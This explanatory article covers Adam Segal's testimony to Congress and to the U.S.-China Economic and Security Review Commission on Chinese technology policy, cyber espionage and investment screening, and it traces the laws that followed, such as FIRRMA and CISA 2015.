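# Adam Segal's congressional testimony on China, technology competition and cybersecurity

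## Who is Adam Segal, and when has he testified?

Adam Segal is an American scholar of Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research and membership organisation in New York. Between 2006 and 2022 he testified at least six times before the US Congress or a commission that advises it. He discussed China's effort to build its own high technology, cyber espionage, Chinese purchases of American technology companies, and how the United States should respond.

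Two of the six appearances were before House committees. The other four were before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel of outside appointees that Congress created in 2000. The Commission holds hearings and sends Congress recommendations but cannot pass laws, so most of Segal's congressional testimony reached Congress indirectly.

### Career

Segal worked on arms control before turning to Chinese technology. According to his Council on Foreign Relations staff biography, *Adam Segal*, he was previously an analyst for the China Project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, where he wrote about missile defence, nuclear weapons and Asian security. He has a doctorate in government from Cornell University and has been a visiting scholar at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

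His first book, *Digital Dragon* (2003), is a study of China's high-technology enterprises. *Advantage* (2011) is about how American innovation could meet competition from Asia, and he testified twice that year. *The Hacked World Order* (2016) is about the geopolitics of cyberspace. At the Council, he was a senior fellow in China studies in 2006 and for counterterrorism and national security studies in 2011. By the end of 2017 he held the Ira A. Lipman chair in emerging technologies and national security and ran the programme on digital and cyberspace policy. He still holds both posts.

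He has also directed four of the Council's independent task forces, which bring together former officials, executives and scholars to agree on a joint report. Their reports were *Chinese Military Power* (2003), *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet* (2013), *Innovation and National Security* (2019) and *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022). The Council takes no institutional positions on policy, so the views and recommendations in Segal's testimony are his own.

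From April 2023 to June 2024 he worked for the Biden administration, advising the State Department's bureau for cyberspace and digital policy and leading the writing of the government's international strategy in that field. The strategy's main idea was "digital solidarity", which Segal explained in a Hoover Institution (2025) interview as the view that the United States cannot act alone and is better off when its allies' economies are innovative too. He said it would not be great if the top ten AI companies were all American. He took early versions of the strategy to partners abroad, including at a session in Singapore. All six of his known testimonies came before this job, and he gave them as an outside expert with no administration's policy to defend.

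### How a House committee hears a witness

Committees normally invite their witnesses, and the majority party has most of the say over who is invited. Six days before Segal's 2017 hearing, for example, Denny Heck, a Democrat, wrote to the Republican chairmen to ask for a witness from the Treasury, which has a large role in reviewing foreign investments (House Financial Services Committee, *Examining the Operations of the Committee on Foreign Investment*, 2018). No Treasury witness testified that day, but Andy Barr, who chaired the subcommittee, promised to invite Treasury officials to a later hearing.

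Staff brief committee members shortly before a hearing. The majority staff's memo for the 2017 hearing, the House Financial Services Committee's *Examining the Operations of the Committee on Foreign Investment* (2017), went out three days ahead and contained little more than the witness list and a paragraph on the hearing's purpose. Witnesses also file a prepared written statement for the record. House rules require committees to get these statements in advance where practicable, which is why Segal's is dated 12 December 2017, although he spoke on the 14th.

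At the hearing, each witness has five minutes to summarise the prepared statement aloud, and then members ask questions. The time for questions varies, and a vote on the House floor limited it at Segal's first House appearance, in April 2011. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Communist Chinese Cyber-Attacks, Cyber-Espionage and Theft of American Technology* (2011), the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, let one colleague go first, then used the ten minutes before the vote for his own questions and told the four witnesses to be succinct. Segal's spoken answers from that day are therefore short, and his prepared statement is the better guide to his views.

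Members can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and the answers go into the printed record. The volume for the 2017 hearing includes written answers from the other four witnesses but none from Segal. Its typesetting stamp is dated 2 October 2018, seven weeks after President Trump signed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, the law on the subject of the hearing. Anyone who used Segal's evidence while drafting that law presumably worked from the prepared statement or the hearing itself.

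### How a Commission hearing differs

The Commission has twelve members. The Senate's majority and minority leaders choose six, and the Speaker and minority leader of the House choose the other six (Mulloy, 2011, *Opening Statement of Commissioner Patrick Mulloy*). Commissioners are not sitting legislators, but some are former ones. Fred Thompson, a former senator from Tennessee, co-chaired part of the 2006 hearing at which Segal testified. Members of Congress can also testify before the Commission, as Senator Lindsey Graham and four congressmen did at that hearing.

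The Commission's remit is narrower than a committee's and more constant. It reports every year on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China, according to *China's Five-Year Plan, Indigenous Innovation and Technology Transfers, and Outsourcing* (2011), its web page for Segal's June 2011 hearing. Two commissioners chair each hearing and divide it into themed panels, usually of three witnesses. Segal's panels in 2011 and 2022 had ninety minutes each. The format leaves more time for questions than a House subcommittee hearing with a vote pending. In 2006, the discussion with Segal's panel takes up some eighteen pages of the transcript. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission June 2011* (2011), the Federal Register notice of the 2011 hearing, invited any interested party to file a written statement.

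The Commission then uses the testimony in its annual report. *The China Model* (2020), a chapter of the 2020 report, lists the written testimony for that spring's hearing among its sources, alongside staff research. Segal's evidence to the Commission therefore reaches Congress regularly but slowly, and commissioners decide what to pass on. A House subcommittee is closer to lawmaking, and of Segal's six appearances, the 2017 hearing had the shortest path to a statute. Barr opened it by calling it the start of the committee's study of investment screening, and he praised a member of his subcommittee, Robert Pittenger, for work already under way on reform.

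### The appearances

| Date | Body | Hearing | Segal's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2006 | The Commission | China's Military Modernization and U.S. Export Controls | China's civilian high-technology economy and its military value |
| 15 April 2011 | House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations | Communist Chinese Cyber-Attacks, Cyber-Espionage and Theft of American Technology | Cyber espionage as part of Chinese technology policy |
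| 15 June 2011 | The Commission | China's Five-Year Plan, Indigenous Innovation and Technology Transfers, and Outsourcing | Chinese innovation and industrial policy |
| 14 December 2017 | House Financial Services Subcommittee on Monetary Policy and Trade | Examining the Operations of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Chinese technology acquisition and the screening of investments |
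| 13 March 2020 (in writing only) | The Commission | A "China Model?" Beijing's Promotion of Alternative Global Norms and Standards | Technology competition and technical standards |
| 17 February 2022 | The Commission | China's Cyber Capabilities: Warfare, Espionage, and Implications for the United States | US responses to Chinese cyber operations |

Segal's 2020 testimony was entirely written. The Commission had planned a hearing for 13 March, with Segal on the third panel, but the Capitol complex closed to the public as COVID-19 spread. The official record, the Commission's *A 'China Model?'* (2020), contains his prepared statement and his written answers to commissioners' questions. The Commission's *Dr. Adam Segal*, a biography issued for the 2022 hearing, wrongly says that he testified at a roundtable in April 2020. That roundtable, held online on 27 April, covered only the first panel's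 topic and had four other speakers.

An earlier biography, the Commission's *Adam Segal*, written for the 2020 hearing, calls the June 2011 event "China's Innovation and Industrial Policy". That is close to the name of Segal's panel, "Indigenous Innovation and Industrial Policy", but it is not the hearing's title. The biography gives 2011 as his most recent Commission testimony, which is decent evidence that he did not testify there between the two hearings.

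Searches found no testimony by Segal before a Senate committee, but they may have missed some. The list is weakest after 2022, because no dedicated search covers those years. The Commission scheduled all four of its hearings with Segal in the Russell, Hart or Dirksen buildings, where Senate committees meet, so a listing that gives only the room can look like Senate testimony.

### The 2006 testimony

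Segal's earliest known appearance came two months after Beijing published its long-term science and technology plan, which informed much of his later testimony to Congress. The plan called for *zizhu chuangxin*, which he translated as "independent innovation". The usual English term is now "indigenous innovation", meaning a policy of developing technology at home to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. In that appearance, Segal discussed the civilian economy on a panel about China's defence industries, alongside Roger Cliff of the RAND Corporation and Richard Bitzinger of the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies.

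Segal (2006), in *The Civilian High-technology Economy*, began by explaining why laptops and mobile phones mattered to a hearing on the Chinese military. The army can buy dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses, from civilian firms. Skills and techniques also move over time from civilian factories into weapons production. Chinese planners wanted to speed this up, so they were funding research programmes that spanned civilian and defence agencies and removing barriers between the two. This was an early form of the policy later known as civil-military fusion.

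He then argued that China was much less innovative than people might assume from its research spending and exports. Research spending had risen from about 0.6% of national output in 1995 to 1.5% in 2005, with a target of 2.5% for 2020, and in 2005 the country had become the largest exporter of mobile phones, laptops and digital cameras. But foreign-invested companies accounted for between two thirds and four fifths of electronics exports, and their share had grown since 1996. Private technology firms struggled to borrow, because banks lent according to political priorities and local officials used loans to keep failing state companies in business. Government money made up 80% of venture capital. China had "pockets of excellence" in certain firms and coastal cities, but it lacked a system that produced innovation generally.

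In the statement, Segal discussed Huawei, the telecommunications company, which other analysts were citing as proof that civilian success could add to military strength. He doubted that it was a broader model. State backing had helped Huawei, but such backing also weakens market pressure, encourages companies to seek favours, and gives officials a reason not to let their chosen firms fail. On this view, Beijing's two aims conflicted, because the more the state steered civilian technology towards military needs, the less likely a broadly innovative economy became.

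He also conceded to the hearing on military modernisation that China's lack of wider innovation might not matter in a war over Taiwan, which was its immediate concern. Commercial improvements and weapons bought from Russia had already made Chinese forces stronger across the strait. China could therefore equip itself for that war despite its long list of weaknesses.

The prepared statement has no recommendations for Congress. It ends by arguing that counts of patents, papers and engineers are weak measures, and that analysts should look at how well universities, companies and the military work together. The Commission still quoted Segal in its letter to congressional leaders of 22 May 2006, printed in its *China's Military Modernization and U.S. Export Controls* (2006). The letter uses his remarks on Beijing's efforts to connect the civilian and defence economies as an example of China trying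 to improve its state-owned arms makers. The quotation leaves out his doubts about whether those efforts would work, although the letter does call the arms makers inefficient as a group.

The Commission's letter then makes five recommendations: more openness from Beijing about its military aims, a new export control law, closer coordination with allies, consultation with American companies, and more checks on where licensed exports end up. Segal argues for none of these in his statement. The commissioners had clearly read him, but their quoting him is not evidence that he shaped their recommendations.

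## What did he tell Congress in 2011 about Chinese innovation and cyber espionage?

Segal's two 2011 statements, on cyber espionage in April and on innovation policy in June, both draw on China's 2006 science and technology plan. In April he told a House subcommittee that Chinese hacking of American companies had to be understood as part of a wider effort to stop depending on foreign technology.

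### The 2006 plan and its three tracks

According to Segal (2011), in *Innovation, Espionage, and Chinese Technology Policy*, the plan aimed to cut China's dependence on foreign technology from about 50% to 30% or less. Dependence here means spending on imported technology as a share of that spending plus domestic research funding. At 50%, China spends equal amounts on the two, while at 30% it spends three yuan on imports for every seven on research. China could therefore reach the target by raising its research budget, without importing any less. Theft would also help, because companies don't pay for the designs they steal.

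Segal described three tracks towards the goal: industrial policy, innovation strategy and espionage. Officials run industrial policy from the top. The plan included twenty "megaprojects" in fields such as microchips, nanotechnology and crewed space flight (in June he put the number at eighteen). Officials also used the state's buying power, announcing in 2009 that companies wanting a place in the government's procurement catalogue would have to show that their products contained indigenous innovation and no foreign intellectual property. Beijing also developed its own technical standards for mobile phones, wireless networks and DVDs, and it made foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. Segal added that weak protection of intellectual property helped Chinese firms, at least in the short term.

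Segal told Congress that China's innovation strategy works from the bottom up. It borrows from Silicon Valley and the Route 128 district around Boston, and relies on small start-ups, venture capital and cooperation between universities and industry. He said that Chinese espionage includes older methods as well as hacking, and that Chinese nationals had recently faced charges over the theft of radiation-hardened microchips and precision navigation devices.

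China's innovation strategy can turn into industrial policy. For example, a professor might found a company to sell a research finding, do well, and then take money from the 863 Program, a state fund for high technology. Segal found the link with espionage harder to show. He pointed to programmes that offer Chinese scientists abroad capital and cheap property if they return, and to a *New York Times* report that some Chinese nationals had applied for government money to develop technology stolen from American companies. The applications are evidence that thieves hoped for state funding, but not that the state ordered the thefts.

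### How far he blamed the Chinese state

Segal said the Chinese state at least tolerated much of the hacking, encouraged it in many instances, and directed it in some cases of espionage. He relied mainly on *Shadows in the Cloud*, a 2010 report by two groups of security researchers, which described spies using criminals' methods and networks. Some of the stolen information reached the black market, and some seemed to reach a Chinese government body. This fits well with the state tolerating and encouraging hacking, but it is weaker evidence that the state directed it, and Segal gave no specific case of that.

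Rohrabacher, the subcommittee's chairman, opened the hearing with a Reuters story about secret State Department cables that traced a series of attacks to a specific unit of the Chinese military. Segal's prepared statement cites apparently the same story, published the day before, but only for a survey of how companies respond to breaches.

He was also careful about attributing individual attacks. He wrote that since January 2010 hackers had stolen information from Google, Nasdaq, DuPont, Johnson & Johnson, General Electric, the security company RSA and at least a dozen others, but that it was "uncertain" how many of the attacks came from China. At the December 2017 hearing on foreign investment, Segal (2017) listed the same six companies in the same order in *Chinese Technology Development and Acquisition Strategy and the U.S. Response*, but this time he blamed "Chinese-based hackers" for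 all of the thefts.

Six more years of investigation may well have justified the firmer wording, but he did not explain the change. The 2017 sentence has no footnote, whereas the 2011 one cites a list of incidents and a Bloomberg report. "Chinese-based" also describes only where the hackers were, not whether they worked for the state, a question he had tried to answer by degrees in 2011.

### His advice in April

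Segal put defence at home first. He questioned whether private companies could hold off state-backed attackers, and whether the usual remedies, partnership with government and information sharing, were adequate. He said "some" had suggested extending a Pentagon scheme to other critical companies, but he did not quite endorse the idea. Under the scheme, forty defence contractors shared information about attacks in return for help with network defence. He also told companies to assume that nothing they stored digitally was completely secure, and to manage the risk.

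In his spoken remarks, recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, he added that the United States had to raise costs for Chinese hackers, probably with "some forms of active defense". He did not say what he meant by the term, which can cover anything from planting decoys on one's own network to breaking into the attacker's.

He also wanted American companies to speak up about cyberattacks. When Google announced in January 2010 that it had been attacked, it said the same attacks had affected thirty other technology companies. Segal said none of the others then came forward. They did not want to alienate Beijing, and they feared local officials, who could fine them for invented safety violations, refuse building permits or subsidise their competitors. Many companies also preferred not to know about attacks because of the cost and legal liability. In a McAfee and SAIC survey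 of 1,000 companies, cost had kept more than half from investigating breaches.

In the debate inside China, some officials preferred start-ups, foreign investment and stronger intellectual property rights to indigenous innovation. Chinese companies expanding abroad also stood to lose if their home market became isolated. Segal wanted the United States to find and support both groups. He thought they should oppose espionage too, since firms that rely on stolen foreign secrets have less reason to invent anything.

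This was the weakest part of Segal's advice. At the hearing he prefaced the claim about espionage with "I suspect, although I have no evidence", and he acknowledged that the same officials also wanted to reduce dependence on the West. In his prepared statement he said he expected progress to be slow and uneven, and he gave network defence priority over trying to shape Chinese opinion.

### The other witnesses

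Segal disagreed with the other three witnesses more about remedies than about the threat. Russ Carnahan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether China would work with the United States on cyber threats. Pat Choate of the Manufacturing Policy Project expected no real cooperation. He said the United States had stolen whatever technology it could between 1790 and about 1838, and any developing country would feel obliged to do much the same. Richard Fisher of the International Assessment and Strategy Center thought Chinese leaders would not talk until they felt powerful enough, and would then want to rewrite the rules. Edward Timperlake, a former Pentagon official, expected them to talk, but only to their own advantage.

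Segal said he did not fundamentally disagree with most of this, but offered "a glimmer of hope". Parts of the Chinese bureaucracy had begun to think about their own vulnerability to attack, and members of the Ministry of State Security were taking part in discussions. He did not expect progress on those fronts.

Choate's remedies were domestic. He wanted better security at the Patent Office, which he assumed hackers regularly broke into, and he complained that it published technologies that other agencies were trying to keep from hostile countries. Fisher asked for an annual government report on Chinese cyber warfare and cited an estimate that cyber espionage cost the United States almost $200 billion a year. Segal gave no estimate of the cost, and he was the only one of the four to propose building up potential allies inside China.

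Rohrabacher then asked about joint ventures with Chinese companies. Choate said the ventures gave away American technology, and Fisher and Timperlake agreed that they would help China build competitors. Segal agreed about aerospace and avionics, but said that companies in many other sectors had moved to wholly owned subsidiaries and learned to keep their most advanced components out of China. Rohrabacher replied that hackers could get the plans anyway, which was a fair objection because keeping a component out of China does not protect a design stored on an American network.

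### The June testimony

Two months later, in *Chinese Technology Policy and American Innovation*, Segal (2011) said little about espionage and concentrated on whether China's indigenous innovation policy worked and how to push back against it. He thought the policy was likely to be counterproductive. China was building the "hardware" of innovation, such as laboratories and research budgets, but not its "software", meaning the laws, institutions and habits that carry an idea from the laboratory to the market. Officials also tended to equate the cutting edge with existing products, which encouraged copying.

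He gave patents as an example. China led the world in filings, but the government subsidised them, and many covered only a product's appearance or were "utility" patents, which examiners do not review in depth. Dieter Ernst of the East-West Center in Honolulu, who sat on the same panel, was less dismissive of utility patents, noting in his statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that they had helped Germany, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to catch up. Asked whether slow political reform in China reduced the risk, Segal said that it would delay the next big breakthrough, but that Chinese companies would keep moving up the product chain and more jobs would gradually move to China.

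His June statement goes further than the April one on pushing back against Chinese policies. Because so many Chinese leaders shared the goal of technological independence, he expected a new policy to replace each one that Washington defeated, comparing this to a game of "whac-a-mole". He still wanted the United States to raise the issue at summits and to act with Japan and the European Union. China had promised to separate government procurement from innovation policy, partly because the United States expressed strong concern at a meeting in January 2011, but it was too early to tell whether Beijing would keep the promise.

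Segal thought American leverage was small, so most of his recommendations were for changes at home:

- lower or no capital gains tax on investments in start-ups
- more research money for risky projects and young scientists
- a 20% tax break for companies that do joint research or work with American universities and federal laboratories
- easier visas and a smoother path to citizenship for skilled immigrants

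Commissioner Michael Wessel disputed the point about leverage. He recalled that more than 20% of China's exports went to the United States, while only 5% or 6% of American exports went to China, and argued that China therefore needed the American market more. Returning to the issue later in the session, Segal said that cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) were hard to bring partly because information was lacking and companies did not want to lead a complaint for fear of being punished for it later in the Chinese market. He said anonymous, aggregated data from companies would help, but he was not sure he would make reporting compulsory. This idea is more practical than his April appeal for companies to be more vocal, because no single company has to take the risk.

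### The WAPI dispute

Segal cited a dispute over WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks that competed with WiFi, as evidence that united pressure could work. In December 2003 the Chinese government announced, without consulting Chinese or foreign companies, that WAPI would be mandatory for every wireless product sold in China. It also kept one of the standard's algorithms secret on national security grounds, so Intel and other foreign companies would have had to work with one of 24 licensed Chinese vendors.

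The companies refused to transfer technology and threatened to stop selling wireless chips in China. Secretary of State Colin Powell, Commerce Secretary Don Evans and the US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, then signed a letter that hinted at a WTO case. Beijing eventually backed down, as Segal told the House subcommittee in April.

This was only a partial victory for foreign companies. In June, John Neuffer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that WAPI had since become a de facto standard. Mobile handsets sold in China now had to contain both a WAPI chip and a WiFi chip.

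Ernst had found much the same pattern in three other areas of Chinese innovation policy. Beijing starts with very demanding rules, foreign companies and some Chinese exporters object, and officials then relax some of the requirements and leave the rest ambiguous. Wessel said more bluntly that the Chinese might delete a policy from the written record and practise it anyway. Pressure can evidently soften a rule, but there is much less evidence that it changes the aim behind the rule, and Segal's own "whac-a-mole" comparison suggests that it does not.

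The WAPI case is a poor guide to espionage because WAPI was a published regulation, foreign companies controlled chips that China needed, and the WTO could hear complaints. Chinese officials could deny having any hacking policy to withdraw. According to Segal, they usually answered complaints by pointing out that hacking was illegal in China or that China was itself a victim.

### The agreement and the laws that followed

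In 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack the other's private companies for commercial gain. Segal said in his 2017 statement that cybersecurity companies then noticed a significant decline in Chinese activity, but that more recent reports suggested China was testing the agreement's limits by targeting dual-use technologies, which it might not cover. The agreement matches his 2011 advice to try to change Chinese behaviour, and it was a better result than he had led Carnahan to expect. But it was a deal between two presidents rather than an act of Congress, and Segal did not credit it to the reform-minded officials he had wanted to support.

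The closest match among the laws is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015), which Obama signed that December. It set up a voluntary process for companies and the federal government to share signs of attacks and ways to defend against them, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). It also gives companies that share information some protection from liability, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Segal had named liability as one reason companies avoided learning about attacks.

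The resemblance is only partial. The scheme he mentioned gave a small group of members the Pentagon's help in return for information, whereas the 2015 law offers protection from lawsuits. That protection does not help a company whose main fear is retaliation in China. He had also doubted that information sharing was enough against a state. Congress did not pass a law making some incident reporting compulsory until 2022.

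Congress let the 2015 law lapse when its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and again for a few days after a temporary extension ran out on 30 January 2026. President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but it lasted only until the end of that September. Another stopgap keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. A long-term renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

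The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses the same subject as Segal's advice but adopts none of it. It lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets, a right he did not ask for in either 2011 statement. Such a suit also requires a company willing to put its name to a complaint, which he had said was hard to find.

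## What did he advise on Chinese investment in 2017, and what did Congress enact?

By December 2017 Chinese companies were bidding for American chipmakers and buying small stakes in American start-ups. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, could examine the bids for chipmakers but often not the small stakes in start-ups. Segal told a House subcommittee that reforming CFIUS should be only a small part of the American response.

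### What CFIUS could and could not review

CFIUS is a group of government departments led by the Treasury. President Ford set it up in 1975 amid worries about oil states buying American assets, and in 1988 Congress gave the president power to block deals. In 2017 CFIUS could review a purchase that might give a foreign buyer control of an American business. Companies usually chose whether to file. The Director of National Intelligence assessed the threat, and CFIUS then cleared the deal, negotiated conditions or recommended that the president block it. Presidents blocked only five deals before the law changed in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). That number is a poor measure of CFIUS's effect because nobody knows how many deals it deters, as Nancy McLernon, who represented foreign-owned companies at the hearing, pointed out.

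Control did not require a majority of the shares. Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, told the subcommittee that a large enough stake with board seats or special voting rights could count as control. But Denny Heck, a Democratic sponsor of the reform bill, listed gaps in CFIUS's powers at a later hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *H.R. 4311, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (2018). CFIUS could not stop a foreign intelligence agency from buying empty land near a military base, because there was no business on the land to review. It could not review a stake just short of control, even one that gave the investor insight into a critical technology company. Some joint ventures were covered by neither CFIUS nor export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send listed goods or know-how abroad.

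### Segal's case

In his prepared statement, Segal argued that buying companies was only one of the ways China obtained foreign technology. Others included research spending, theft and pressure on foreign companies in China. General Motors, for example, reportedly could not get Chinese purchase subsidies for its Volt hybrid until it passed engineering knowledge to a joint venture with a Chinese carmaker. CFIUS had no authority over such arrangements.

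He cited an estimate from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that Chinese companies had made about $34 billion in bids for American semiconductor companies since 2015. Several of the largest bids failed. Political opposition stopped offers for Micron and Western Digital, and President Trump had blocked the $1.3 billion purchase of Lattice Semiconductor three months before the hearing.

Segal thought Chinese investors were responding to this scrutiny by taking smaller stakes. A report from the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office found that Chinese investors took part in about 10% of all venture deals in 2015, compared with an average of 5% over 2010–2016. One state-backed fund bought a minority share in Neurala, which was developing AI for cars, robots and drones and had been talking to the US Air Force. A consultancy then questioned whether Neurala's technology was still safe for American users.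 A small stake could therefore make the Pentagon lose a supplier even if no secrets leaked.

It was also hard to tell who was behind an investment. Segal described how a Chinese fund owned by a private businessman tried to buy Aixtron, a German company. A subsidiary of China's national semiconductor fund had offered a loan for the deal. Months earlier, Aixtron's share price had fallen after another Chinese company cancelled a large order. That company's parent owned shares in the same subsidiary. These links suggest coordination but do not prove it, and Segal concluded only that economic and strategic motives were difficult to separate.

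By 2017 civil-military fusion was a national strategy in China, which made the buyer's motive less important because even a purely commercial purchase could end up helping the army. Segal saw little difference between the technology in a self-driving car and in a self-driving tank. In his 2017 statement, he did not repeat his 2006 doubts about whether such a policy would work.

He advised caution mainly because the American and Chinese research systems were closely connected, so controls could hurt both. He wrote that nearly 40% of China's science and engineering papers in international journals had co-authors based in the United States. In his spoken remarks, he said that over 40% of Chinese scientists' co-authors were American. The first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of co-authors. Neither measures how much American research gains from the work. He expected AI to follow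 the same pattern. He cited researchers such as Andrew Ng, who had moved between American institutions and Chinese companies, and Google's announcement the day before of a research centre in China.

### His three principles

Segal's first principle was that the United States should combine CFIUS reform with trade pressure on China and support for American science. He complained about vacant science posts in the White House, the proposed cuts to research agencies, and a "new tax law" that would tax graduate students' tuition waivers. That law was still a bill when he wrote, and Congress dropped the tuition provision from the final version.

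Second, he said that unilateral action would be of limited use. Asked about this by Al Green, a Texas Democrat, he said that the United States monopolised very few technologies and that Chinese delegations were visiting Israel every week, according to the House Financial Services Committee transcript. Without broad agreement among America's partners, Chinese buyers would find most technologies elsewhere. He therefore recommended allied controls, although his prepared statement said that past efforts to control dual-use technology gave little confidence that such an agreement would work.

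The third principle was that CFIUS needed more capacity to handle its growing number of cases and to find out who was behind an investment. He also wanted the committee to draw on academics and companies to judge which technologies would matter in two to five years.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether the United States would be at a disadvantage once other countries caught up. Segal said it should insist on greater reciprocity, since several Chinese high-technology sectors were closed to American investors while American universities and laboratories were open to China. He did not say what Washington should do if Beijing refused, or whether CFIUS should review minority stakes, although his evidence made a good case for such reviews. He said only that he supported "many of the specific reforms" that earlier witnesses had mentioned.

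### The other positions at the hearing

Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department until that January, wanted to regulate the technology itself, whoever was buying it. A licence requirement applies equally to a sale, a joint venture or an acquisition, and does not deter unrelated investment. He said the government already had ample legal authority but lacked "will, and resources, and time, and commitment". Like Segal, he thought unilateral controls generally backfired, but he had helped create a way to impose them quickly on sensitive technologies while the United States sought its allies' agreement.

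Alan Estevez, who had represented the Pentagon on CFIUS, wanted to extend the committee's powers to more joint ventures and to bankruptcies, where a foreign buyer might acquire a failed company's technology. He also wanted the committee to look for patterns, because many individually harmless purchases could together leave too much of an industry under foreign ownership.

Robert Pittenger, the North Carolina Republican who wrote the House bill, read out calls for reform from four senior officials, and none of the witnesses disagreed. He then questioned Wolf's credibility, blaming the Obama administration's export control reforms for helping China's military to modernise. Wolf replied that the reforms had eased trade with close allies so that officials could concentrate on enforcing the embargo on China. Pittenger also stressed that the bill named no country, did not ban Chinese investment,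 did not cover every joint venture and did not make CFIUS consider reciprocity.

### What Congress enacted in 2018

In August 2018 Trump signed the annual defence act, which included the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) and the Export Control Reform Act. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2018) described the final FIRRMA as "somewhat less sweeping" than the 2017 bill.

In the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018*, Congress let CFIUS review some foreign investments that don't give the investor control of an American business. The business must deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor must gain access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a part in important decisions. Passive investors in American-run funds are generally exempt. The act closes much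 of the gap that Segal's venture capital figures had indicated.

FIRRMA also addresses hidden state backing. Investors must declare certain deals if a foreign government holds a substantial interest in the buyer. The Commerce Department must report on Chinese investment every two years through 2026 and identify the ultimate owners.

Congress enacted the bankruptcy provision Estevez had sought, and under FIRRMA, CFIUS may consider patterns of recent deals. Congress relied more on Wolf's approach to joint ventures. The Export Control Reform Act (United States Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2019) applies export controls regardless of the type of transaction and specifically mentions joint ventures.

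FIRRMA authorised $20 million a year for CFIUS from 2019 to 2023. It allowed filing fees of up to $300,000 or 1% of a deal's value, whichever is lower, and let departments hire CFIUS staff more quickly. Congress noted that CFIUS's reviews had grown in number by 55% between 2011 and 2016, while its staff had grown by 11%.

In FIRRMA, Congress let CFIUS share information with allied governments and said that the committee's chair should set up a formal process for doing so. Congress also urged the president to help allies build similar screening systems. These provisions fall short of the list of controlled technologies agreed with allies that Segal wanted, and much of their language is advisory.

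The Export Control Reform Act is closer to his view. It states that multilateral controls are the most effective and that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. When the United States identifies an emerging technology to control, the State Department must propose that allies control it too. If the allies have not agreed after three years, U.S. officials may decide whether to keep the unilateral control.

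**Emerging technologies.** The same act requires a regular process for identifying emerging technologies essential to national security. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing them and whether controls would harm American research, which were Segal's two main worries. The act also calls for expertise from industry and universities, and an advisory committee must identify technologies likely to develop in five or ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4817*. Segal had wanted CFIUS to have this kind of outside advice, but Congress put it mainly in the export control system. CFIUS receives regular reports on the results.

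Neither act funded research or put trade pressure on China. FIRRMA's position on reciprocity is nearly the opposite of Segal's. It states that American openness encourages other countries to open their markets.

### Did his testimony influence the 2018 laws?

There is little sign that Segal's testimony shaped FIRRMA. The Senate version of the bill dates from 8 November 2017, according to BillSponsor's *Senate Bill 2098* (2017), five weeks before he testified. By then, Pittenger and Senator John Cornyn had spent more than a year studying CFIUS.

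The bill changed afterwards, so the timing does not rule out some influence. But when Heck and Pittenger introduced a revised draft in April 2018, they credited officials, companies and other witnesses, and did not mention Segal in their opening statements.

Segal's advice also overlapped heavily with other people's. All five witnesses asked for more resources for CFIUS, and Kimmitt called the shortage its greatest problem. Heck raised cooperation with allies before any witness had spoken. Wolf argued against unilateral controls before Segal did, and the act's three-year rule resembles the system Wolf had described. Wolf's one recommendation at the end of the hearing was a large government effort to identify emerging technologies. The act required this, although *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, from Wolf's law firm, Akin Gump, notes that the Commerce Department had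 always had the power to impose controls on such technologies.

Segal's most distinctive contribution was his warning about entangled research systems. The act's instruction to consider the effect on American research is consistent with that warning, but an exporter could have asked for the same instruction.

At the end of the hearing, one member, Foster, recalled a number "like, 150 billion" for Chinese investment in start-ups and asked whether it had come from the testimony. Segal's statement does not give that figure for start-up investment. It uses $150 billion as the upper estimate for China's semiconductor programme and as the target size of its AI industry in 2030.

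### Later laws on research and outbound investment

Congress returned to research funding in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, mostly to subsidise factories in the United States. The act also authorised much larger budgets for science agencies, which is closer to what Segal had asked for. But an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. For 2024, the act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

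Outbound rules cover American investment in Chinese technology companies, the reverse of CFIUS's usual case. The Biden administration created a programme at the Treasury to screen some of these investments. *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025) records a July hearing of a House Financial Services subcommittee at which its chairman, Warren Davidson, was still calling for a law. Congress passed one that December as part of the annual defence act. It covers fields including semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. Segal had warned in 2017 that American business partnerships in China could speed up China's military modernisation, but he did not propose screening outbound investment.

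### How his warnings have held up

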